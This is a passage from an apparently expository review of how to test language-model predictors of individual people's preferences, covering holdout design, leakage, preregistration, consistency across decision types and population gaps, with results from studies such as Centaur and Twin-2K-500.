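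A further analysis shows that little of this accuracy depends on information about the person. Deng and colleagues fitted small decision trees to the 400 learning answers, using features of the products and the same seven survey answers. One tree was 65.8 percent accurate on the repeated answers, compared with 62.6 percent for the language model. Shuffling the survey answers among people changed none of the tree's yes-or-no predictions, so it was relying on the products alone. Another tree, which used a score for each of the two traits, was 68.5 percent accurate, and 65.2 percent after shuffling, so using the right person's scores added about three percentage points. The trees had an advantage because they were fitted directly to human answers. But a tester who held out people and products and reported only accuracy could easily mistake accuracy that comes from product information for evidence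 that a method captures differences between people.

Deng and colleagues limit their claim to the pricing task. They also applied the approach to questions about biases in judgement, but adding any one of nine candidate traits did not detectably improve predictions over those made with no personal information. Each comparison included at most 20 people, so a gain of a point or two could have gone unnoticed.

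### Studies used in training and studies held out

Holding out whole studies can lead to a very different conclusion about a model, as it did with Socrates. Its developers fine-tuned an open language model on 170 social science experiments and held out another 40. They released one version trained with supervised training, which makes the answers people actually gave more probable. The other version used preference optimization, which shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. Ahn and colleagues scored both versions on the share of variance in people's deviations that the predictions explained.

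| Model | 170 studies used in training | 40 held-out studies |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates, supervised training | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Socrates, preference optimization | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned on any of the studies | 1.50% | 1.77% |

The supervised version explained five times as much of the variance as the untuned model on the training studies, but less than half as much on the held-out studies. The held-out studies were probably not harder, since the untuned model did slightly better on them. Most of what supervised training taught the model about individuals must therefore have been specific to the studies it trained on. The version with preference optimization scored half as high on the held-out studies as on the training studies, which put it level with the untuned model.

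Socrates was not fine-tuned from GPT-4o-mini, so comparing the two cannot show exactly what fine-tuning added or removed. Socrates may also be useful for other purposes. Deng and colleagues note that its developers mainly evaluated how well it predicted the distribution of answers in each experiment, which does not require telling individuals apart.

Few tests include new populations. Deng and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the distribution of survey answers in some countries, then tested it on unseen questions, unseen countries and a separate survey. This study, too, tested predictions of how answers were distributed rather than how individuals answered.

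### Centaur and its critics

The best-known attempt to predict behaviour in new experiments is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts each choice from the experiment's instructions and a record of what the person has done so far in it.

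They scored it by negative log-likelihood:

score = average of −ln(probability given to the option the person chose)

Lower is better. The percentages below convert each score back into a typical probability for the chosen option.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialized psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in the training experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
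| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Choice among three options with unknown rewards | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | None available |

Binz and colleagues tested their model on data increasingly unlike its training data, Psych-101. They first held out a tenth of the participants in each experiment to test the model on new people. To test it on a new story, they used a task that replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the same structure. They also used a three-option task, which was only partly new because Psych-101 contained similar tasks with two options and with more than three. Finally, they tested the model on logical reasoning, having deliberately left all such studies out of the training data.

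Centaur beat Llama each time, which is good evidence that fine-tuning on many experiments can improve predictions in others. It also did well in six other types of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. The logical reasoning result is weaker than the comparison with Llama suggests. The data came from an earlier study that based its items on a law school admission test, whose questions normally have five options. If the study's items also had five, a probability of 19 percent is no better than random guessing.

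The tests also leave a large gap for someone who wants to predict Joan's preferences. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 lacks information about individual differences, such as age and personality, and leans heavily towards people in rich Western countries. The information Centaur is given about a person is mostly her earlier choices in the same session, which nobody would have before asking her anything. Centaur did worse than GPT when Peng and colleagues used it to build digital twins. They suggest that this could be because Centaur is built on an older Llama model, because of the format of their prompts, or because their task was too different from Centaur's training data.

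Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked whether Centaur's predictions depend on the task at all. They altered the text Centaur received in the four tasks where it had predicted people best. One version removed the instructions, another kept only the sequence of past choices, and a third replaced the instructions with an order to always pick the option labelled J.

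Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks without instructions or with the false ones. When given only the past choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. In an email to Live Science for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding wrote that overfitting can go unnoticed if the test data contain the same shortcuts as the training data.

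A defender of Centaur can reply that no participant was ever told to pick J, so ignoring that instruction gave better forecasts of what participants did. Centaur also predicted best with the original text, so the instructions contributed something. But a company might want to know how people would respond to instructions nobody has tried yet. A predictor that does not reliably follow its instructions is a poor choice for that use, and holding out 10 percent of participants would not reveal the problem. Liu and Ding recommend testing such models on unusual cases, but do not reject the general approach.

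Other critics question whether Centaur explains anything. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive scientist, told The New York Times (2025) that the goal of his field is understanding, and Binz agreed that Centaur does not yet offer a new theory of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* acknowledges that Centaur predicted people better than existing models in 159 of 160 experiments, and calls Psych-101 a valuable resource. A predictor can be useful without explaining anything, but an explanation would help users anticipate where it will fail. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found failures in short-term memory and reaction times, where Centaur differed considerably from people.

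### How test answers reach the predictor

Leakage can still make a held-out test unreliable. It occurs when a test answer, or a close substitute for it, reaches the predictor before the test.

The most direct way for test answers to reach the model is through the persona. Joan may tell an interviewer that she would vote against any new tax, and the test may then ask about a new tax. Twin-2K-500 asked people some questions twice, which gives an idea of how much this can inflate a score. If the persona included their earlier answers to the same questions, a predictor that copied them would explain about seven times as much of the variance in deviations as the digital twins did.

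Near-duplicate questions are harder to judge. If the test asks whether Joan supports a higher library tax, the persona might include her view on library funding, on property taxes, or on public spending in general. Whether these count as leakage depends on how the predictor will be used. A company that will always have customers' answers to similar questions can include them in the test, provided it describes the predictor as one that needs them. If it will have only a general profile, it should remove them. Removing the most similar answers from the persona first, then less similar ones, and scoring the predictor after each removal shows how quickly accuracy falls.

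A model can learn a study's published results from its training text, even when nobody has published the individual answers. People tend to stick with an option that is already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but did not reproduce the effect in a newly designed one. They suggest that descriptions of the classic experiment in the training text probably influenced the twins. Someone who had tested only the classic version would have concluded that twins respond to defaults as people do.

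This is one pair of experiments, and the two may have differed in other ways that matter. The twins also failed to show two other well-known effects of adding an option to a choice, so a finding's fame does not guarantee that they will reproduce it. A cleaner test would use several established findings and a new version of each, with the same structure but different wording, products and numbers. If people respond the same way to both versions and the predictor does well only on the familiar one, leakage is the likely cause.

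Developers can also cause leakage by adjusting the prompt until the test score improves. With 600 test answers and a true accuracy of 62 percent, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about 2 points. If a developer tries ten equally good prompts and their errors are independent, the best one will score about 3 points too high on average. Real prompts tend to fail on the same cases, which makes the inflation smaller, but Deng and colleagues' gain was only 5 to 7 points. Peng and colleagues also tried other models and settings, and the best raised the average correlation from 0.197 to 0.232. They kept the original setting for their main results, so this search could not inflate them.

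The same thing can happen across research teams. Peng and colleagues report about 15,000 downloads of the Twin-2K-500 dataset. Even if each team holds out its test answers properly, others will tend to copy the methods that happened to do well on these particular people. Newer language models may also have been trained on the data.

Language-model output can also leak into the human data, when survey-takers let a chatbot answer for them. The "human" answers are then partly a language model's and will be easy for a similar model to predict. Abdel Haq and colleagues told participants early in their survey how to answer a question that would appear much later. They excluded the 148 people who failed this check in the first round. An AI agent they tried on the survey in spring 2025 failed the check in all four attempts, though a newer agent might pass.

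### Asking the model before publishing the human answers

Keeping the results secret is one way to block leakage through published findings. Abdel Haq and colleagues did this in their study of which of two life stories people would prefer for themselves. A research assistant had drafted the stories by early November 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and people made their choices in March and April 2025. The researchers put the same choices to a version of GPT-5.4 dated March 2026 before publishing the stories or the results. They did not use the paper's sample stories in the study.

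The human answers were almost a year old when OpenAI released the model, so secrecy rather than timing protected the test. Thousands of participants had seen some of the stories, and one of them might have posted a story online, but that would not have revealed which lives people preferred overall or how much income they would give up for a longer life. The model could not have copied those estimates from a publication either.

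Even with this safeguard, the model may have read about how Americans value money, health and family. Abdel Haq and colleagues did not want to exclude that material, because their hypothesis is that ordinary writing contains this information. Success with these stories is therefore weak evidence that the model can predict preferences people rarely write about.

Secrecy also cannot stop researchers from favouring whichever method turns out best. Abdel Haq and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for an immediate choice and, separately, for a choice after reasoning. The choices after reasoning predicted people's choices better, but the immediate choices gave better estimates of what people would trade for a longer life or an easier job. Those estimates were within 50 percent of the human values, while the estimates after reasoning were off by 50 to 150 percent. The paper reports both sets of results, along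 with those for six other OpenAI models. Anyone using the method on a new subject would have to pick one version without knowing which would do better there.

The researchers chose the wording of the prompt without looking at the human answers. They tested four ways of labelling the options on 2,500 pairs of stories, and chose A and B partly because the typical preference for the first story was close to zero with these labels. They ran this check on the older GPT-4o, but GPT-5.4's immediate choices had an order effect about five times as large as people's and in the opposite direction, so researchers have to repeat the check for each new model version. Randomizing the order keeps the effect from distorting the average results, but the effect could still make a prediction about a single choice wrong.

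Abdel Haq and colleagues repeated the analysis after giving GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then again after adding their answers to eight questions about their attitudes to things like risk, work and a long life. Neither addition meaningfully improved the results. Models trained after the results came out in May 2026 may have had them in their training data, so tests of those models need new stories or new answers.

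### What to register before the test

Preregistration means filing a dated plan before seeing the results, so that others can check whether the researchers changed it. A plan for testing a preference predictor should do the following.

1. State the claim in one sentence, including the target preference, the people, the kind of question and the period. Name the held-out design that matches it.
2. Fix the predictor: the dated model version, the full prompt, the contents of the persona, the settings, and the number of runs per prediction.
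3. Divide the data before anyone reads the answers. Hold out whole people, whole questions or whole studies, as the claim requires, and publish the random seed or the list.
4. Describe how the team will search personas for test answers and near-duplicate questions. Someone who has not seen the predictions should decide what to remove.
5. Say whether the questions, the answers or similar findings have ever been public, and compare those dates with the model's. If the questions are well known, include new versions.
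6. List the data used to choose the prompt, and how many prompts, models and settings the team tried.
7. Choose the scores and baselines, including a measure of deviations, the item mean, the same model without a persona, and personas shuffled among people. Plan to ask some participants the same questions again.
8. Plan at least one test with essential information removed or falsified, such as the instructions, and say how far accuracy should fall if the predictor uses that information.
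9. Set the number of people and the number of questions or studies separately, and calculate the uncertainty over whichever of these the claim generalizes to. Give the rules for excluding participants, including those who seem to have used AI.
10. Say what result would count as failure, and what narrower claim, if any, the team would still make.
11. Store the predictions with a date before collecting or opening the human answers, and commit to reporting every comparison in the plan.

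## Testing across kinds of decision

Suppose Joan buys the most complete car insurance on offer. If a predictor takes this as a sign of general caution, it will forecast that she keeps her savings in the bank and refuses a risky operation. Both forecasts depend on how consistent people's caution is across kinds of decision. If Joan takes more risks with her savings than with her car, a predictor that is right about every policy she buys can still be wrong about her investments, however good the language model is.

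### How far people's own choices carry over

In *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. People described how willing they were to take risks, made risky choices for money, and reported how often they did risky things such as smoking. Their self-descriptions and reported activities shared one general factor, which stayed stable over six months among the 109 people who repeated the tests. But people's self-descriptions were only weakly related to the risks they took for money in the laboratory.

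People's choices outside the laboratory are more consistent when the decisions are more alike. In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) compared employees' choices across five kinds of insurance with how they invested their retirement savings. An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice substantially better than detailed demographics did, but they predicted the riskiness of the employee's investments much less well.

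In *Are Risk Preferences Stable across Contexts?*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) reached a more negative conclusion. They examined the deductibles (the part of a loss that the customer pays) that households chose for car and home insurance. A single degree of risk aversion could not explain both choices, and many households were more cautious about their homes than their cars. Much of the disagreement between the two studies arises from their different standards. Einav and colleagues tested whether people who are more cautious than their peers in one area are also more cautious in another. Barseghyan and colleagues tested whether exactly the same amount of caution fits both areas, and they also assumed that households judge their chances of a claim correctly. The first, weaker kind of consistency is enough for a predictor to rank people by caution, but predicting which deductible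 Joan will pick requires the second.

Patience and generosity also carry over only partly from one kind of decision to another. *Individual Laboratory-Measured Discount Rates Predict Field Behavior* (Chabris, Laibson and colleagues, 2008) measured how 555 people traded smaller, sooner payments against larger, later ones. Patience in these choices correlated with habits such as exercise and smoking, but no correlation exceeded 0.28. *Humans Display a 'Cooperative Phenotype' That Is Domain General and Temporally Stable* (Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand, 2014) found that people who paid to help others in one game tended to do so in other games, and again about four months later. Willingness to help was unrelated to willingness to punish people who break a norm, although both involve giving up money for the sake of others.

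Simple arithmetic shows what this means for a predictor that infers a general trait. Let b be the correlation between a trait, such as caution, and one particular choice. If the trait is all that two choices have in common, then

correlation between the two choices = b₁ × b₂

If b is 0.5 for both choices, they correlate at 0.25, so one explains about 6 percent of the variance in the other. Even a perfect measure of Joan's caution would explain only b², or 25 percent, of the variance in either choice. The correlation of 0.28 between patience and the habits that Chabris and colleagues studied means that the laboratory measure of patience explains at most 8 percent of the variance in the habits.

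Traits predict totals over several choices better than they predict single choices, because the particular circumstances of each choice partly cancel out in the total. When Chabris and colleagues combined several habits, the highest correlation rose to 0.38. A predictor may therefore be fairly good at judging whether Joan is cautious overall but poor at predicting what she will do on Tuesday. An agent that acts for her has to predict the particular decision correctly, so its persona should contain similar decisions.

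### The interview study of 1,052 Americans

Park and colleagues provide the most complete comparison of decision types within one group. They recruited American adults to match national figures on age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant first talked for about two hours with the automated interviewer, which had 99 scripted questions and added an average of about 82 follow-ups. The script came from an earlier interview study, the American Voices Project, so nobody could have tailored it to the tests.

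Participants then answered the core of the General Social Survey and a 44-question personality test, played five games for real money, and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The recruitment firm counted 1,458 people as finishing the first round, and 1,052 of them finished the second.

The games were standard ones from economics:

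- In the dictator game, a player divides $5 with a stranger.
- In the trust game, one player sends part of $3 to another. The amount triples on the way, and the receiver decides how much to return. Participants played both roles.
- In the public goods game, four players each decide how much of $4 to put in a common pot, which doubles and is then split equally.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn $6 if both cooperate and $4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets $2 and the other gets $8.

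Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each participant's first-round answers using several kinds of persona. Its input never included the answer being predicted, and for personality questions it included no answers about the same trait.

| Test | Demographic facts | Interview and survey | Same prediction for everyone | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions: share matched | 60.4% | 72.8% | 59.3% | 79.5% |
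| Personality: correlation across five traits | 0.73 | 0.86 | – | 0.95 |
| Personality: average error, five-point scale | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Paid games: average error, scale from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

With the same people, model and personas, the gain was large on survey questions and clear on personality, but there was none on the games. On personality, the fall in error from 0.65 to 0.47 is better evidence than the correlation that the predictions are specific to each person, because a typical profile can also produce a high correlation.

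A newer model predicted survey answers better but did not reduce the error in the games. Given the combined persona, GPT-4o, the study's original model, matched 68.3 percent of survey answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 matched 4.5 percentage points more. Given interviews alone, both models had an average error of 0.28 in the games.

An older method, gradient-boosted trees, was also at least as accurate as the language model on the survey. This method combines many small decision trees, and it matched 72.6 percent of answers when the researchers trained it on other participants' answers to each question. The language model had the advantage of not needing those answers. An open language model fine-tuned on other people's answers, with interviews and surveys in the prompt, reached 75.2 percent. Fine-tuning with only demographic facts in the prompt reached 62.2 percent, so most of the gain came from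 the interviews and surveys.

In each of the five experiments, participants saw different versions of a scenario, such as one in which a nursing-home employee switched patients' medicines either deliberately or by accident. The simulations were fairly good at ranking the experiments by the size of their effects, but they overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. A researcher who used them to plan the medicine study would recruit about 25 people for each version, but would need 94 to detect the real effect.

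Three of the researchers later cofounded a company that develops simulations of people. The team had finished the design, data collection and first analyses by then, and made the revisions afterward.

### Did the interviews contain the test answers?

Some survey questions closely resembled interview questions. A language model compared all 54,694 possible pairs and flagged 24 survey questions as near-duplicates. Park and colleagues confirmed these by hand and found two more, and an independent coder who checked 500 pairs found another. The researchers dropped all 27 and scored the remaining 150. If they had kept the 27, accuracy from interviews alone would have been 72.4 percent instead of 69.4 percent.

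This screening compares questions, so it does not remove answers that people volunteer while discussing something else. For example, a participant who says she votes in nearly every election has largely answered whether she voted in 2016. On questions whose answers the interviews neither stated nor implied, predictions from interviews were still about 5 percentage points more accurate than predictions from demographic facts, compared with 9 points overall. Answers stated or implied in the interviews therefore explain only part of the gain.

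The survey persona raises a similar problem. When the model predicted whether a participant thinks sex before marriage is wrong, the prompt included her opinion of sex between teenagers aged 14 to 16. No two survey questions were similar enough to count as duplicates, but a language model judged that a person's other answers stated or implied about 55 percent of the answers to be predicted. A pollster who adds one question to a long survey will have equally close information, but a company that knows only what Joan buys won't.

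The combined persona's accuracy fell from 72.8 to 70.7 percent when its predictions were compared with answers people gave two weeks later, while accuracy from interviews alone fell only from 69.4 to 68.5 percent. Some of the accuracy that survey answers add therefore seems specific to the day people gave them. The combined persona was the most accurate on both occasions.

### Why the paid games were different

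For the games, a well-chosen set of fixed answers is a harder baseline to beat than the sample mean. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the open model on other participants' choices, with only demographic facts in the prompt. The model predicted the same answers for every participant, and its average error of 0.25 was lower than Claude Opus 5.5's with any of the personas it was given.

The interviews contained a little information about who was more generous. Within each game, the correlation across people between predicted and actual choices averaged 0.11 for the combined persona and 0.04 for demographic facts. The correlation between people's own choices made two weeks apart averaged 0.44. A correlation of 0.11 is too low to usefully predict how much a particular person will share.

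Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves and what they value without showing how those values affect behaviour when money and reputation are at stake. Frey and colleagues found a weak link between self-descriptions and paid choices, which supports this explanation. In addition, none of the interview transcripts stated how the person would play, and a model found some basis for inferring it in only 5.5 percent of cases.

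If predictions fall short because the persona lacks information about behaviour, adding the person's past behaviour should improve them. It did in Aguiar's study of real-money choices, although the model there also had other people's answers to the task it was predicting. Park and colleagues propose adding records of observed behaviour, or answers about how people would divide hypothetical sums. A direct test would give the model a participant's choices in four games and have it predict their choices in the fifth. No one has run this test yet, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

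The researchers also point to over-rational predictions, which Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality. For each game, they identified the choice that would earn a player the most and measured how much closer the simulations' choices were to it than real people's. On average, the simulations were closer by 0.042 with demographic facts and 0.043 with the combined persona. For comparison, participants moved 0.013 closer between rounds.

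That average hides very different errors.

| Choice | People | Combined persona | Demographic facts | No personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money sent in the trust game | 68% | 52% | 54% | 50% |
| Share given to the common pot | 74% | 56% | 56% | 50% |
| Players who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 64% | 70% | 98% | 100% |

Giving nothing to the pot earns a player the most, so the simulations were too selfish in that game, which accounts for most of the excess. In the trust game, the most profitable choice was to send everything, because receivers returned 47 percent of the tripled money on average, or about $1.41 for each dollar sent. The simulations sent less than people did. In the prisoner's dilemma, where refusing to cooperate always pays more, they cooperated too often. "Over-rational" is a poor description of these errors as a whole. The simulations mostly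 stayed near the choices the model makes without information about the player, and the personas moved them far from that default only in the prisoner's dilemma.

Peng and colleagues found more direct evidence of over-rationality using questions with right answers. Digital twins tended to show perfect knowledge where their human counterparts did not, and their answers showed a better grasp of numbers. The twins were also more likely to choose what to watch or read online in order to influence later recommendations.

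How serious this is depends on the target preference. If a shop wants to know whether Joan will notice a surcharge, a twin that always notices will be wrong whenever she would miss it. But if an agent is buying for Joan, she would probably want it to notice. A developer who tests only against what people do will penalize an agent for avoiding their mistakes, but testing only against good decisions won't show whether the agent can predict Joan.

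### Which subjects are easier to predict

Comparing raw accuracy across subjects is misleading, because a yes-or-no question is easier to guess than one with seven options. Park and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

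| Subject | Interview states or implies the answer | Interview | Survey answers | Both | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and votes | 26% | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 24% | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Descriptions of oneself | 72% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Facts and behaviour | 70% | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Individual personality questions | 53% | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

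Interviews worked best for facts and self-descriptions, which people often mention when they talk about their lives. Survey answers worked better for attitudes, since the prompt already contained many other attitudes. Personality questions were an exception. Agreement was low even though the interviews often gave some basis for an answer, and people also answered these questions less consistently.

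The headline accuracy of 72.8 percent combines all the subjects except personality. About a quarter of the 150 questions concern facts and behaviour, such as whether someone has a supervisor at work, and the combined persona matched 81 percent of those answers. On questions about attitudes, which are closer to preferences, it matched 71 percent of answers for political attitudes and 69 percent for social and moral ones.

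The digital twins in Twin-2K-500 show a sharper contrast. Ahn and colleagues separated ten questions about support for particular policies from 29 other questions and measured how much of the question-specific signal the twins recovered in each set.

| Questions | Question-specific signal, as a share of variance in deviations | Amount the twins recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ten on policy support | 55.7% | 13.4 points |
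| 29 others | 49.7% | 0.4 points |

People's answers to both sets of questions showed lasting individual differences. The twins captured about a quarter of this variation on the policy questions and less than a hundredth on the others. A developer who tested only policy questions would have had a much better impression of the method. Ahn and colleagues note that the comparison cannot show whether the personas lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it.

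The 19 follow-up studies seem to contradict this result. Peng and colleagues found that, after allowing for differences between studies, the correlation between twins and people was higher for outcomes involving thinking skills, dealings with technology, and social subjects such as conflict, helping others and personality. It was lower for political subjects and for questions with a more socially acceptable answer, which twins seemed to favour.

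"Politics" probably covers different kinds of question in the two analyses. A persona that includes Joan's party and ideology helps predict whether she supports a given policy. One of the follow-up studies asked, among other things, how people view someone who donates to both parties, which Joan's party predicts less well. The analysis by subject was also exploratory, and with only 19 studies, the result for any one subject may depend on the few that covered it.

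The personas contained people's answers to 85 questions on cognitive ability, which probably contributed to the success with thinking skills by helping the model rank people. Even if the twins ranked people in roughly the right order, they could still be more knowledgeable as a group than the people they represented.

The Dutch study by Jia and colleagues instead measured how closely the spread of predicted answers matched the spread of real answers. The match was best for family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity. It was worst for personality, and for social integration and leisure. Personality scored poorly in this study and well in the interview study partly because the tests differ. Park and colleagues' best personality figures are for trait scores, each of which averages several answers, and the combined persona matched only 47 percent of the individual answers.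 Jia and colleagues also found that personas did best on questions where people vary little, so a subject can seem easy to predict because most people agree about it.

### Purchases and willingness to pay

Shopping agents need to predict trade-offs, such as how much more Joan would pay for a hotel room with a view. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) told language models that a user relied on them for all decisions and asked them to choose between two rooms. The rooms in the 240 pairs differed in view, floor, club access, minibar, guest smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ranged from 1,600 to 3,200 Hong Kong dollars a night.

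The researchers then fitted a standard model of choice, which gives each room a score and makes higher-scoring rooms more likely to be chosen. If β is the change in score from adding a feature, or from adding one dollar to the price, then

willingness to pay for a feature = −β(feature) / β(price)

For example, if a harbour view adds 0.6 to the score and each extra dollar subtracts 0.002, the view is worth 300 dollars.

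The larger models' choices gave meaningful values, which were generally higher than those from an earlier study of human guests. The values rose when a model was given the persona of someone on an all-expenses-paid business trip or examples of expensive past choices, and fell when it was given a student persona or examples of cheap past choices. Several smaller models were unusable because they kept choosing the first option or appeared to prefer higher prices.

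The models respond to information about the user in the expected direction, but the experiment does not show that they respond by the right amount. The business traveller and the student were invented, and Reusens and colleagues use the human values as a reference, not as correct answers. A model that lowered every student's budget by the same amount would look just as sensible in this test, even if it was wrong about most students. The upward tendency also matters in practice, because an agent with little information about Joan might spend more of her money than she would.

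Past purchases can mislead as well. If Joan's only hotel bookings are from a conference her employer paid for, an agent that copies them will overspend on her holiday. A proper test would collect real travellers' choices, hold out their later bookings, and compare the agent with two simple rules: one that assumes everyone is willing to pay the average amount, and one that fits the choice model to each traveller's own history. Some of the test trips should differ from the earlier ones in purpose and who pays.

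The evidence on real individuals is discouraging. In the purchase test by Deng and colleagues, a decision tree that effectively used only product information beat the best language-model method. The test's questions were also hypothetical, so even a high score would not have shown what people do when they have to pay.

### Voting and deliberating for someone

Some researchers propose that software could take part in collective decisions for people who lack the time. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, fine-tuned models on Brazilians' preferences among policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted preferences held out of the training more accurately than a "bundle rule", which assumes that people always favour the proposals of the candidate closest to their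 declared politics.

This baseline is sensible because a digital voter that only follows party lines adds nothing to a ballot. But the bundle rule ignores how popular each proposal is. Some proposals appeal to voters on both sides, and a model could beat the rule by identifying those proposals, without telling one left-wing voter from another. A stronger baseline would be the most common choice on each proposal among people with the same politics.

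Simulated respondents are known to follow party lines too closely. Park and colleagues measured how strongly people's attitudes correlate with their political ideology. The average correlation was 0.26 for the participants, 0.57 for simulations from demographic facts and 0.38 for those from the combined persona. Richer personas reduced the exaggeration, but the simulated citizens were still more predictable from their ideology than the real ones. Such simulations are most likely to misrepresent people like Joan, who votes as her neighbours do but hates property taxes.

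Shared errors are especially harmful in a vote. If 48 percent of a large electorate supports a health tax and a model is wrong about a quarter of voters on each side, it will predict 49 percent support (0.48 × 0.75 + 0.52 × 0.25), and the tax still fails. If the model is also biased towards the tax and wrongly predicts a yes for another 3 percent of voters, it will predict 52 percent support, and the tax passes. Peng and colleagues found this kind of bias in twins, which were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for better healthcare for everyone.

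A representative has to do more in a deliberation than in a vote, because it has to respond to other people's proposals. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Jarrett, Pislar and colleagues define a good representative as one that can take a person's place and still lead the group to an equivalent outcome. They fine-tuned language models to stand in for participants in a process for finding statements that a diverse group can accept, and concluded that the approach is feasible.

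Judging by the outcome fits the purpose of a group decision, but it can hide failures to represent individuals. If nine people out of ten agree, a representative could misstate the tenth person's view without changing the result. Tests should therefore include close decisions and separate scores for how well people who disagree with the majority are represented. Researchers should also ask each person whether she accepts what the representative said for her, since people join a debate to have their reasons heard as well as to affect the result.

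### The evidence by type of decision

Outside treatment and organ-allocation choices, the best evidence for each type of decision is as follows.

| Decision type | Best evidence | Baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, social and moral opinions | Park and colleagues: 69–71% of answers matched | 61–62% from demographic facts | Good when the persona contains related opinions |
| Support for particular policies | Ahn and colleagues: 13.4 points of question-specific signal recovered | Zero from the item mean, out of 55.7 available | Real but partial knowledge of individuals |
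| Personality traits | Park and colleagues: average error of 0.47 | 0.65 from the sample mean | Useful for traits, weaker for single questions |
| Paid games, predicted from interviews and surveys | Park and colleagues: average error of 0.29 | 0.28 from the sample mean, 0.25 from a better fixed answer | No useful gain |
| Paid choices, predicted from other paid choices | Aguiar: average error of 3.54 rows | 4.29 rows from the median choice | Promising, but needs other people's answers |
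| Questions with right answers | Peng and colleagues: better than average at ranking people | Real people's knowledge | Twins are too knowledgeable |
| Hypothetical purchases | Deng and colleagues: 62.6% accuracy | 65.8% from a tree relying on products alone | No advantage over a simple rule |
| Trade-offs made as a user's agent | Reusens and colleagues: personas shift spending in the expected direction | None for real individuals | Untested on real users |
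| Choices among policy proposals | Gudiño and colleagues: better than following party lines | The bundle rule | Promising, but needs a baseline that includes each proposal's popularity |
| Taking part in deliberation | Jarrett and colleagues: a feasibility study | The outcome with the real person present | Too early to rely on |

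## Testing across populations

Park and colleagues report 72.8 percent accuracy for survey questions, averaged over 1,052 people. Such an average can be high even when the predictor is often wrong about a small group. Suppose a predictor is right 75 percent of the time for 950 people and 45 percent of the time for another 50. Its pooled accuracy is 73.5 percent, only 1.5 points below its accuracy for the larger group.

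Pooling several countries can also raise a predictor's correlation across people when all it knows about them is where they live.

Predictions can be equally accurate for every group but make different kinds of errors in each. For example, a city might predict which residents want a night bus, when 50 of 100 older residents and 50 of 100 younger residents want one.

| Real preference and prediction | Older residents | Younger residents |
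|---|---|---|
| Wants the bus, predicted to want it | 30 | 50 |
| Wants the bus, predicted not to | 20 | 0 |
| Does not want it, predicted to want it | 0 | 20 |
| Does not want it, predicted not to | 50 | 30 |

The predictor is 80 percent accurate for both groups, but it predicts 30 percent support among older residents and 70 percent among younger ones. A city that relied on these predictions would design the service mainly for younger residents. Testers should therefore report both the number and the direction of the errors in each group.

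### One test in the United States and 63 countries

Language models may do worse for some populations only because the questions are harder, so it helps to hold the method fixed. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested the same four models on ten questions from the General Social Survey and on 16 questions from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. Two of the models were Anthropic's Claude models and two were Meta's Llama models. The prompts contained only demographic facts, and each model made predictions for about 100 people per question.

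Chen and colleagues' main baseline was a lookup table. For each person, it gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics, or among a broader group if too few match. They built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on people from the other half.

On the American questions, the table matched 58.9 percent of answers. The best language model tied with it, and the worst was 9 points behind. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2 percent using the same facts. On the World Values Survey, the table matched 38.8 percent of answers, and the language models were 11 to 22 points lower.

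Differences between the American and international tests account for part of the larger shortfall abroad. Eleven of the 16 international questions used ten-point scales, while the American ones had two to four options, so an exact match was much harder. The international personas also left out political views and party. When Chen and colleagues instead measured how far predictions fell from the actual answers, the best model missed by 1.83 steps on average, against 1.74 for the table. The figures pool all 63 countries, so it is unclear which populations the models predicted worst. Overall, a company with survey data from these countries would have done better with the table than with the models.

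### Measuring stereotyping

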